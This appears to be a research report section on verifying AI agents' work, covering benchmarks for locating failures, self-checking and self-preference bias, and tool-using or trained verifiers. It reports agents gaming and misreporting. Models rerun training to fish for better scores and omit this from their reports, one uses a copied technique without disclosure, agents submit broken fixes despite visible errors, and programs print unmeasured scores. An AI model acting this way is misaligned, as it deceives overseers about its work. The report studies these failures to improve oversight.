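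The benchmark Who&When contains failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, in which people have marked the decisive mistake. Its creators reported in 2025 that language models found the exact step in 25.5% of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. *ReCast* (October 2026) tested three newer models that judge a run step by step. They found the exact step in 30% to 32% of runs from automatically generated systems and 17% to 21% of runs from hand-built ones. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22% to 27% for both parts together, and about 60% if an answer may be up to three steps off, though in a ten-step run that allowance can cover seven steps. Both papers use step-by-step judging as a baseline for their own methods, so these figures don't represent the best available systems.

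High scores on such benchmarks should be compared with the score of a rule that ignores the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service runs. They replayed 596 failures and could identify a step that made success impossible in only 66. In the others, the agent had given up, and by convention the label went to the step where it did, usually near the end. On the 66 confirmed cases, the last-step rule did about as well as chance. The same rule would score well on crash logs, because the error message is normally on the last line.

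Naagarajan and Streif asked the language model Mistral-24B whether each run had failed, and it answered yes for 99% of them. Ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to failure gave an AUC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Ranking them by number of steps gave 0.72. Whether a run succeeded depended on the final state of a database, which the transcript did not show.

In TRAIL, a benchmark from 2025, the verifier must find every error in a run instead of one decisive mistake. TRAIL contains 148 runs with 841 marked errors of about 20 types. Sanayei and colleagues report that Sauron beats TRAIL's original verifier on all three of its measures. One of these, joint accuracy, requires both the right place and the right type of error. Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of marked errors that the verifier finds, but *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026)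 defines it as the share of reported errors that are real. A verifier that reported every type of error at every step would get a perfect score under the first definition and a very poor one under the second, so the two papers' joint accuracies are not comparable.

*CodeTracer* (2026) collected more than 3,000 runs by coding agents and marked the incorrect steps. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, reached an F1 score of 16% at finding these steps without additional tools. About 17% of the steps it flagged were incorrect, and it found about 16% of all the incorrect steps. Its F1 score fell from 18% on the easiest runs to 13% on the hardest, although it processed more than twice as much text on the hardest runs.

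## Does it matter if a model checks its own work?

"Self-checking" can mean three things. An agent may review a run in the same conversation in which it wrote the program, with its plans and reasoning still in context. The agent's software may instead make a fresh call to the same model, which receives only the new prompt. Or the software may call a different model, so that the agent as a whole still checks its own work, but the model reviewing the run did not write the program.

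AIDE and AutoMind both verify with a fresh model call. AutoMind's published settings use a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, for that call, while AIDE lets users choose the verifier's model separately. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the verifier throughout, so it checked its own programs in some runs and programs written by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 in others.

A model that checks its own work may repeat the mistakes it made when writing the code, and it may favour work that resembles its own. A different model would still rely on a log printed mostly by the program the first model wrote.

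### Shared blind spots

A model will often notice its own slips, such as a misspelt column name, on a second reading. It is more likely to miss a fault that comes from a false assumption. In the log-loss bug from AIRA_2, a comment contained the false assumption that the function idxmax returns the numbers 0, 1 and 2. A model that assumes this when it writes the program will probably assume it again when it reads the program, even in a fresh call.

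The best-known early evidence on review within one conversation comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023), which had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, so it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it fixed mistakes. Those models are out of date, and current ones often correct themselves while reasoning. But GPT-4 had no new information when it reviewed its answer, and a verifier that reads an uninformative log is in much the same position.

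Using another company's model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would produce part of this overlap between any two respondents. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so the problem may grow as models improve.

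A checker can also have the same practical limits as the model that did the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D render that GPT-5.5 faked. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry to detect the fake, and a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. The page also cites GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work, whose automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

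A model that checks its own experiment can carry its assumptions over into its reading of the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a leading model in autumn 2026, tested other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues don't report whether a fresh call to the same model, or a different model, would have noticed the real cause. A few lines of ordinary code that counted how many runs had hit the limit would have made it obvious.

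### Submitting with the error in view

Agents sometimes misread even a log that contains clear signs of failure. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in GPT-4o's attempts at SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. In one attempt, a function returned rows of zeros instead of probabilities. The agent edited the code and reran its test script. The output still contained warnings and some rows of zeros, but the agent concluded that every sample now had non-zero probabilities, deleted the script and submitted its repair.

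The researchers built their test cases from runs in which the agent had executed a test script and then submitted its repair despite errors, warnings or other signs that the bug remained. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the bug report, the developers' own fix, the agent's repair and the run's recent history, and kept the cases where o4-mini judged that the agent had wrongly believed the bug was fixed. They then cut each record right after the last test output. Thirteen models each received these records as if the history were their own and had to produce the next thought and action. The published rates are consistent with a set of 151 cases.

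Another call to o4-mini scored each response. A response got 2 points if it recognised that the bug remained and took a sensible next step, and 1 point if the step was misdirected. It got 0 if the model thought the bug was fixed, submitted, cleaned up its files or did nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues publish the share of zeros and the average score, from which the other two shares follow:

| Model | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
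|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner (incomplete) | 7.0% | 9% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5% | 30% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 23.8% | 7% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 36% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 7% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 15% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.7% | 8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 11% | 48% |

DeepSeek-reasoner's result is incomplete because some of the records were too long for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was overconfident less often than Qwen2.5 32B, a small open model, but it also took a sensible next step less often.

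Every case is a point where an agent had already gone wrong, so these rates don't show how often agents submit broken work in ordinary use. GPT-4o had submitted too early in all of them, but surprisingly, when the researchers put it back at the same point, it repeated that kind of mistake only 31% of the time. Seven of the other twelve models that read the same records had higher rates. A different version of GPT-4o or scoring errors may explain part of the change. Still, many of the original mistakes seem to have been bad luck rather than a permanent inability to read the output, and a second look would have a good chance of catching those.

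The scoring has some weaknesses. The judge's prompt states that the bug is still unresolved, so if o4-mini wrongly selected a case where the repair was good, a model that rightly submitted it would get 0 points. The middle category is also defined inconsistently. In one example, an agent sees a crash that its own edit caused, dismisses it as unrelated and submits. The paper puts this in the middle category, but under the judge's prompt any submission gets 0 points.

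Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human labels on 160 responses from across their benchmark, and the two matched 75.6% of the time. When they ran o4-mini again with more randomness, it matched its own earlier scores in 84.9% and 81.9% of cases. A second call to the same model therefore gives a different verdict fairly often, and a second reading can help only if it sometimes differs from the first. But repeating the check doesn't always produce a measurable gain, and it didn't for the invented promises at Mohammadi's support desk.

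No published study seems to have repeated the MIRAGE-Bench test with 2026 models. On DeployBench, strong models from early 2026 still reported success too soon, but usually after passing a meaningful check of something easier than the task required. This mistake is harder to find in a log because the output shows no failure.

### Preference for one's own output

Models can also favour their own work when they grade it or compare it with other work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce this preference and can make it worse. The article also mentions preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model trained on the judge's output, so using a different model as the verifier may not remove the bias.

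In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard for Epoch's employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a practical problem whatever its cause, but it doesn't prove self-preference, because a model that can't recognise good work might make the same choice. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the model's ratings with another judge's, both on the model's own work and on a third party's.

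In MLR-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated The AI Scientist-v2's research as sounder than Claude Code's, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model inside Claude Code, ranked Claude Code first. Claude's scores are consistent with self-preference, but the comparison covered only ten tasks, and the judges may have disagreed for other reasons.

Self-preference can do less harm in AIDE than in these studies. AIDE's search ranks programs by their printed scores, so the verifier doesn't choose between them. One model also usually writes all the candidates, so a verifier that is lenient towards that model is lenient towards every candidate. This would raise the number of false accepts and lower the number of false rejects, but it wouldn't favour one candidate over another. The bias matters more in systems like The AI Scientist-v2, where a language model chooses the best candidate, if different models wrote the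 candidates. It matters most when someone compares whole agents and uses one agent's model as the judge.

### The log as the agent's own testimony

A log mixes lines from several sources, and they differ in how much they establish:

| Line | What produces it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| KeyError: 'canceled' | Python, when the program asks for a missing column | The lookup failed |
| ConvergenceWarning | A library, when training doesn't settle | The library's own test failed |
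| Validation accuracy: 0.812 | A print statement written by the agent | The program printed this number |
| Saved submission.csv (2500 rows) | A print statement written by the agent | The program reached this line |

The agent that wrote the code did not choose the first two messages, but it decided what the last two would say and when to print them, so those are closer to the agent's own account of its work. Such lines are usually true, and a verifier that ignored them would have little to read. But "Saved submission.csv" is only as reliable as the code that prints it. On AutoMind's salt-deposit task, for example, the program printed a perfect score that nobody had measured.

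Using a different model as the verifier doesn't solve this problem, because every model reads the same lines. A verifier that also has the code can check whether the program computes the number it prints. The agent's software can also record the exit code, the running time and the list of new files. Scoring outside the agent, as in AIRA_2, means the verifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of its own score, which is the most important claim in the log.

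Testimony can also mislead by omission, as recent agents' research reports have shown. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, after adjustment for its slower training and without the parts that broke the task's limits.

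Both agents reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's report didn't mention them. Owen and Bye discovered this because they had the transcripts, which showed that both models had recognised the effect of the reruns on their scores.

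A verifier like AIDE's would probably have passed each of these runs, because each log could be an accurate record of one run. It would have needed the other logs to detect the repetition and the agent's reasoning to identify the purpose of repeating the runs. The transcript is also the agent's own account, but here it revealed more than the final report. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. In all three cases, the remedy for someone who has to decide whether to trust the score is to run the final method again with fresh seeds and report every result.

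GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score on the task with a method based on a partial copy of the published technique. Its training data probably included the paper, and it had searched the code it was given for the technique's abbreviation, SDPO. It mentioned none of this in its report, and the evidence was again in the record of its actions.

### When the author is a good checker

A model can check its own work much more easily when the log contains information that the model didn't produce. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's corrections helped when the researchers used the correct answers to choose which solutions it should revise. In programming, an error message or a failed test can show that a solution needs revision.

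AutoMind builds complicated programs in steps. After the coding model writes a step, ordinary software checks that the code is valid Python and then runs it. If the step fails, the same model rewrites it using the error messages. Luo and colleagues found that valid submissions dropped when the agent wrote each program in one go. The loss of this feedback may partly explain the drop, but the comparison also removed the division into steps.

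MIRAGE-Bench also contains an example of good self-review. An agent had changed how a mathematics library converts its objects to text, but the output of its test script stayed the same. The agent inferred that the change had not worked and added a print statement to see what the function was receiving. The unchanged output contradicted its expectation, so it didn't need a second opinion. However, the error messages in the other cases show that external evidence helps only if the model takes it seriously.

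The author may also have information that a fresh reader lacks. Suppose the telephone agent has found that the 1,900 rows with unreadable dates are all duplicates of other rows. Dropping them is then correct, but a verifier given only the warning may flag a bug. An agent that reviews the run in the same conversation also has its earlier scores in context, so it can detect a sudden jump. The fresh call in AIDE removes this useful context along with the author's reasoning, which might have biased the verifier. The software could restore some of the context by adding the earlier scores and the results of any data checks to the prompt, while leaving out the author's arguments for its solution.

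An outside model can be a poor choice of verifier if it is much weaker than the model that wrote the code. AutoMind's verifier, GPT-4.1 mini, may not share the coding model's false assumptions, but it may also fail to follow what a complicated program does.

### Swapping the verifier

Li had different models check the same agent-written software repairs, which shows how much the choice of verifier matters. GPT-6 Sol typically accepted fewer of the failed repairs than GPT-5 mini but rejected more of the correct ones. In AIDE, switching verifiers this way would remove more faulty candidates from the search but send more sound ones to needless repair, so it wouldn't necessarily improve the final submission.

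Zhang and colleagues swapped the judge on their 160 human-labelled responses:

| Judge | Same score as the human label | Same score when the human label was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 89.5% |

The overall figures are nearly equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised more of the clear failures, but only about a third of the responses were clear failures, so the difference is roughly five or six cases. Changing the order and headings of o4-mini's prompt changed 12.5% of its scores in one version and 22.5% in another. In this test, prompt layout seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of model.

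Neither experiment isolates the effect of checking one's own work, because the verifiers also differ in skill. For that, two models would have to check both their own programs and each other's. Suppose they flag these shares of the faulty programs:

| | Faulty programs by A | Faulty programs by B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 60% | 80% |
| Verifier B | 50% | 45% |

Let *d*<sub>AB</sub> be the share of B's faulty programs that A flags, and so on. The average loss from self-checking is

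*S* = ½ · [(*d*<sub>AB</sub> + *d*<sub>BA</sub>) − (*d*<sub>AA</sub> + *d*<sub>BB</sub>)] = ½ · [(80 + 50) − (60 + 45)] = 12.5 percentage points.

Each verifier and each author appears once on both sides of the subtraction, which cancels out A's greater skill and any difference in how hard the two models' faults are to find. Self-checking is clearly harmful in this example, but A still checks its own programs better than B does, flagging 60% of the faults compared with B's 50%. An agent's developer should therefore compare how well the available verifiers check the agent's programs, and not reject one merely because it also wrote them.

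The same calculation on sound programs would show whether models raise fewer false alarms about their own work. With 100 faulty and 100 sound programs from each model, the test would take 800 verifier calls, and the standard error of *S* would be about five points or less. Finding natural faults and confirming that the sound programs are sound would take far more work than running the verifier calls.

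## Does it help to train the verifier or let it run commands?

A verifier like AIDE's must reach its verdict from whatever its prompt contains. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this kind of judging as

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the work under review, *C* is the context supplied with it, *J* is the model and *ŷ* is the verdict.

Researchers have tried two designs that take more resources. One makes the verifier an agent that can open files and run commands to add evidence to *C*. The other improves *J* by training a model to judge or by giving it detailed criteria for the task.

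### A verifier that opens the files

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the agent version and tested it on 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving certain images in a folder called results. Three coding agents running on GPT-4o attempted the tasks. Three people then judged whether each agent had met each requirement and resolved their disagreements by debate.

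The judging agent first maps the project's files and their dependencies. For each requirement, it finds and reads the relevant file or folder, including images and documents. If it has a record of the coding agent's actions, it also retrieves the relevant passages. A language model then decides from this evidence whether the coding agent met the requirement. None of these components runs the program.

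For the work of one coding agent, OpenHands, the verifier's verdicts matched the human consensus 65.0% of the time when it used the final question alone. Adding the map raised this to 76.0%, reading files to 82.2%, and locating the right file to 90.4%. Retrieval from the action record didn't raise it further. Zhuge and colleagues also built a planning component and a memory of earlier verdicts, but dropped both. The planning component was unstable, and the memory did harm because one wrong verdict led to others. They also dropped a code search, which helped little in such small projects.

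Their published rates also reveal which mistakes the agent avoided. For OpenHands, they imply these shares of met requirements rejected and unmet requirements accepted:

| Verifier | False rejects | False accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no action record | 83% | 7% |
| Single call, with action record | 34% | 26% |
| Agent, no action record | 11% | 8% |
| Agent, with action record | 11% | 9% |

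Without the action record, the single call rejected nearly every requirement. With the record, it accepted more of the requirements that had been met, but also a quarter of those that hadn't. For another coding agent, MetaGPT, adding the record lowered the single call's agreement with the consensus from 84% to 69%, below the 78% that rejecting every requirement would have scored. The verifying agent could open the files and depended much less on the record.

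The agent cost $30.58 for the whole evaluation, only slightly more than the single call's $29.63, because it sent the model only selected passages. It took 118 minutes, compared with 11 for the single call. The human evaluation took 86.5 hours, or about $1,300 at the $15 an hour that Zhuge and colleagues assume.

### More steps or more evidence?

Newer models still benefit from tools. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 runs of agents that searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, they restored the environment as the agent had left it and let the verifier inspect it. Verifiers with tools beat single calls by 0.13 in F1 on average, but reached only 0.72. For budget reasons, Shi and colleagues tested only two models with tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. None of the tasks involved training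 a model.

Extra steps by the verifier help less if they don't reach the decisive evidence. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop software, the verifier read the record to pick the agent's most informative steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more. It matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while hard-coded checks of the applications' final state matched on 113. A screenshot of a terminal shows only part of its output, whereas the hard-coded checks could inspect the result directly.

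### Training on correct verdicts

In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that prompted general-purpose models misread intricate execution logs and subtle differences between files. They trained a verifier, PRDJudge, to judge whole Python projects. Each of their 50 projects comes with a requirements document and about 25 criteria, most of which specify a command to run and the expected output. PRDJudge runs the command and compares the output or files with the criterion. It gives 2 points for a pass, 1 if the program runs but produces the wrong result, and 0 if the program fails to run.

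To collect training data, Fu and colleagues had a large open model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, judge the work of 11 coding agents, and recorded its tool calls and reasoning in 2,147 cases. They kept the 1,742 cases in which the large model's score matched the human label, then removed those with needlessly long records or invalid tool calls. They used the remaining 911 to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

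The table gives the share of scores that matched the human label. The unfamiliar agents had contributed nothing to the training data:

| Verifier | Familiar agents | Unfamiliar agents | Seconds per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 70.5% | 55.5% | 162 |
| Three larger models, untrained | 89.8–90.6% | 87.1–88.1% | 115–175 |
| PRDJudge | 91.8% | 92.7% | 108 |

Training greatly improved the small model, but the results only modestly support the claim that prompted models misread logs. PRDJudge's lead over the best larger model was about six of 513 verdicts on familiar agents, which could easily be chance, and about 28 of 605 on unfamiliar agents, which is more convincing.

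Much of the small model's trouble also came from using tools. When it had to check whether a project had a clear README file, it reached the right score but repeated its closing steps about 170 times and exchanged 347 messages, while PRDJudge needed only nine messages. Models do sometimes misread logs, though. GPT-5.2 once gave a working import function 1 point because the log lacked an exact phrase. PRDJudge read the requirements and the example file first and correctly gave it 2.

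All the verifiers in this comparison had tools, so it doesn't show how training would affect a verifier that only reads a log. The verifiers also had ready-made commands. When Fu and colleagues instead let coding agents design their own interfaces and let PRDJudge adapt the tests, they could no longer tell the agents' errors from PRDJudge's.

PRDJudge processes about 104,000 tokens per criterion, so a typical project takes 2.6 million tokens and 45 minutes. That is reasonable for comparing finished agents but slow for checking every run in a search. A developer also has to pay for the human labels, but only once.

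### Rubrics for data-science runs

AdaPRA (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Kaggle contests and is the closest of these systems to AIDE's setting. A coding agent gets five attempts at each contest and keeps its files between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as a "process reward agent", a reviewer that scores the work while it is in progress.

The reviewer's criteria come from earlier runs. Naik and colleagues gave a language model the records and files of 187 attempts at 38 easier contests, told it whether each attempt had ranked near the top or bottom for its contest, and had it extract the behaviours that seemed responsible. Of the 906 behaviours it found, they kept 519, which were the good behaviours from strong attempts and the problems from weak ones. A second model call grouped these into 17 rubrics, and they added two more by hand to catch agents that submit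 the same solution in every attempt.

Each rubric defines four outcomes: satisfied, violated, not applicable and insufficient evidence. One rubric concerns suspicious validation scores. An agent satisfies it by investigating any score that is more than 20% better than all the others for no obvious reason, and violates it by accepting such a score. The outcome is insufficient evidence if "CV [cross-validation] score values are not visible in the trajectory or workspace". The postcode leak in the telephone task would not count as suspicious under this rubric, because it raised accuracy by only 4%, from about 0.81 to 0.846.

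The reviewer steps in after every 10 turns of the coding agent, or 20 on harder contests, and again when the agent tries to finish:

1. It reads the rubrics and its earlier check scripts, then opens the parts of the record and the files that it needs.
2. Where a rubric calls for a measurement, it writes and runs a small script in its own folder. It can read the coding agent's files but not change them.
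3. It gives each rubric an importance and a probability of success, both from 0 to 1, along with its reasons and a suggested fix.
4. The software sends the coding agent only the rubrics with an importance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6.
5. If the final review finds such a problem, the agent gets one more round to fix it.

The reviewer can also add rubrics for the contest at hand, but only after running a check for them.

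In this scheme, the instructions define "insufficient evidence" as a probability of 0.5, not as a separate verdict. Because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.6, an important criterion that the reviewer couldn't check is sent to the coding agent as an issue to fix, just like a failed one, unless the reviewer also lowers its importance.

Running code can reveal faults that don't appear in a log. In a contest to recognise spoken commands, a wrong file path made every test clip load as silence. The program raised no error and labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". The reviewer found identical predicted probabilities for every clip and traced this to the wrong path.

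A verifier could find other faults by reading the log carefully, without running any commands. In a digit-recognition contest, the agent reported an accuracy of 0.9922, but the log also showed that the saved predictions had an accuracy of 0.9899. The program had recorded the accuracy of its best epoch but made its predictions with the weights from the last one.

### Does AdaPRA raise final scores?

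The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of the best of five attempts and the model cost per attempt, on the 38 easier contests and the 54 harder ones. The coding agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters.

| Reviewer | Easier: percentile | Easier: cost | Harder: percentile | Harder: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | $1.00 | 25.5 | $1.80 |
| Reads files, runs no code | 63.0 | $6.70 | 31.8 | $6.40 |
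| Runs code, fixed rubrics | 67.3 | $7.80 | 31.8 | $8.20 |
| Runs code, adds rubrics (AdaPRA) | 69.0 | $7.50 | 36.1 | $8.20 |

The harder contests are the fairer test because the rubrics came from the easier ones. AdaPRA's gain of 10.6 points on the harder contests is statistically significant. Letting the reviewer run code adds a further gain, but this is statistically significant only on the easier contests.

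These figures also assume that somebody picks the best attempt by its leaderboard score, which an agent can't see. If the agent instead submits its last attempt, which is more realistic, it averages 22.2 on the harder contests without a reviewer, 30.2 with AdaPRA, and 30.4 with the reviewer that runs no code. Reviewing still helped, but running code brought no benefit on these contests and added 1.8 points on the easier ones.

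Part of the improvement may come from the reviewer's advice rather than its error detection. The reviewer probably runs on a stronger model than the coding agent, and it suggests fixes, new types of model and weights for combining predictions. Naik and colleagues did not test a coding agent that reviews its own work using the same rubrics.

The reviewer accounts for 75% of the model costs on the harder contests and 86% on the easier ones, and the same money would buy several more attempts. On the easier contests, five attempts without a reviewer cost about $5 in total, and the fifth averaged 52.9. A single attempt with AdaPRA cost about $7.50 and averaged 56.4. That is a fairly small advantage for the extra money, and it is unknown how agents without a reviewer would do with more than five attempts.

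### When more checking made things worse

Naik and colleagues also replaced their reviewer with DataPRM, a four-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to check data-science work step by step. DataPRM can run code too. With it, the agent's best attempts averaged 54.6 on the easier contests and 23.1 on the harder ones, both lower than with no reviewer.

DataPRM reviewed about ten steps at a time and gave a failing verdict if it found a fatal error in any of them. It reported problems in 75% of its reviews, and it also penalised approaches that the agent had tried before. With DataPRM, the agent produced a valid file in every attempt on the easier contests, compared with 84.5% without a reviewer, but its predictions ranked lower. This comparison is weak evidence about training in general, because DataPRM is also much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no rubrics.

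A reviewer can also invent a bad criterion. In a contest on the strength of concrete, AdaPRA's reviewer added a rubric requiring the spread of the predictions to be at least 80% of the spread of the true values. For a well-calibrated model, the ratio of the two standard deviations is

√(1 − (RMSE / σ)²),

where RMSE is the typical prediction error and σ is the standard deviation of the true values. With an error of 12.1 and a σ of 16.4, the ratio is 0.68. Reaching 0.80 would have required an error of about 9.8, far better than anything the agent had achieved. The agent followed the advice anyway, which raised the ratio slightly and made the error worse. The rubric stayed in force for the rest of the contest. Across AdaPRA's main tests, with and without code execution, the reviewers added 177 rubrics, revised one and retired none.

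More frequent reviews are not always better. In a test with one attempt per contest, the average percentile was 48.4 without reviews, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10, and 52.7 with one every 5.

Even accurate feedback can lead agents to damage their projects. Fu and colleagues gave 12 coding agents PRDJudge's reports and had them revise their projects. Eight improved, but four got worse, including a simple agent built on Claude 4.5, whose pass rate fell from 69.2% to 56.4%. Agents often broke parts that had worked before.

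### A cheap reading first

An agent could use a verifier that needs little compute to read every log, and a more thorough one only when the answer matters and is in doubt. This scheme seems to be untested on machine-learning agents, but a rough calculation shows where it would be worthwhile.

AdaPRA's reviewer costs about $6.50 per attempt on the easier contests, or roughly 75 cents per review. At that price, reviewing 200 logs would cost $150, while reading each log once would cost $2 if a reading costs 1 cent. The verifier from the start of this report correctly flags 40 of 50 faulty runs and wrongly flags 15 of 150 sound ones. Reviewing only those 55 flagged runs would cost about $41. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the number of false rejects would fall from 15 to about 1.5.

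But the number of false accepts rises from 10 to 14, because the deeper check clears four faulty runs and is never run on the ten that the first reading passed. The agent should therefore also check any passed candidate that is about to become the top-ranked candidate in the search, since a false accept does most of its harm there. Twenty of these checks would add $15, bringing the total to about $58.

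Runs that crashed don't need the deeper check, because the exit code already shows that they failed. The check is also poor value when a program trains in seconds, since an unnecessary repair then wastes little time. When every repair takes two hours on a GPU, spending 75 cents to confirm a flag is probably worthwhile.

The cheap verifier could help choose the cases by flagging when it is uncertain. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, three models label each run, cite their evidence and flag uncertainty. An adjudicator, instructed not to take a majority vote, then reassesses the evidence and can add faults that all three missed. The study applies this method to finished runs, where time matters less.

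A verifier's stated doubt is not enough to decide which logs need a deeper check, because a verifier can be confident and wrong. Mohammadi's support-desk verifier missed most of the invented promises in all three of its readings. The speech-recognition program would probably have passed a quick reading too, and only a rule that sends every new top-scoring program to the deeper check would have caught it.
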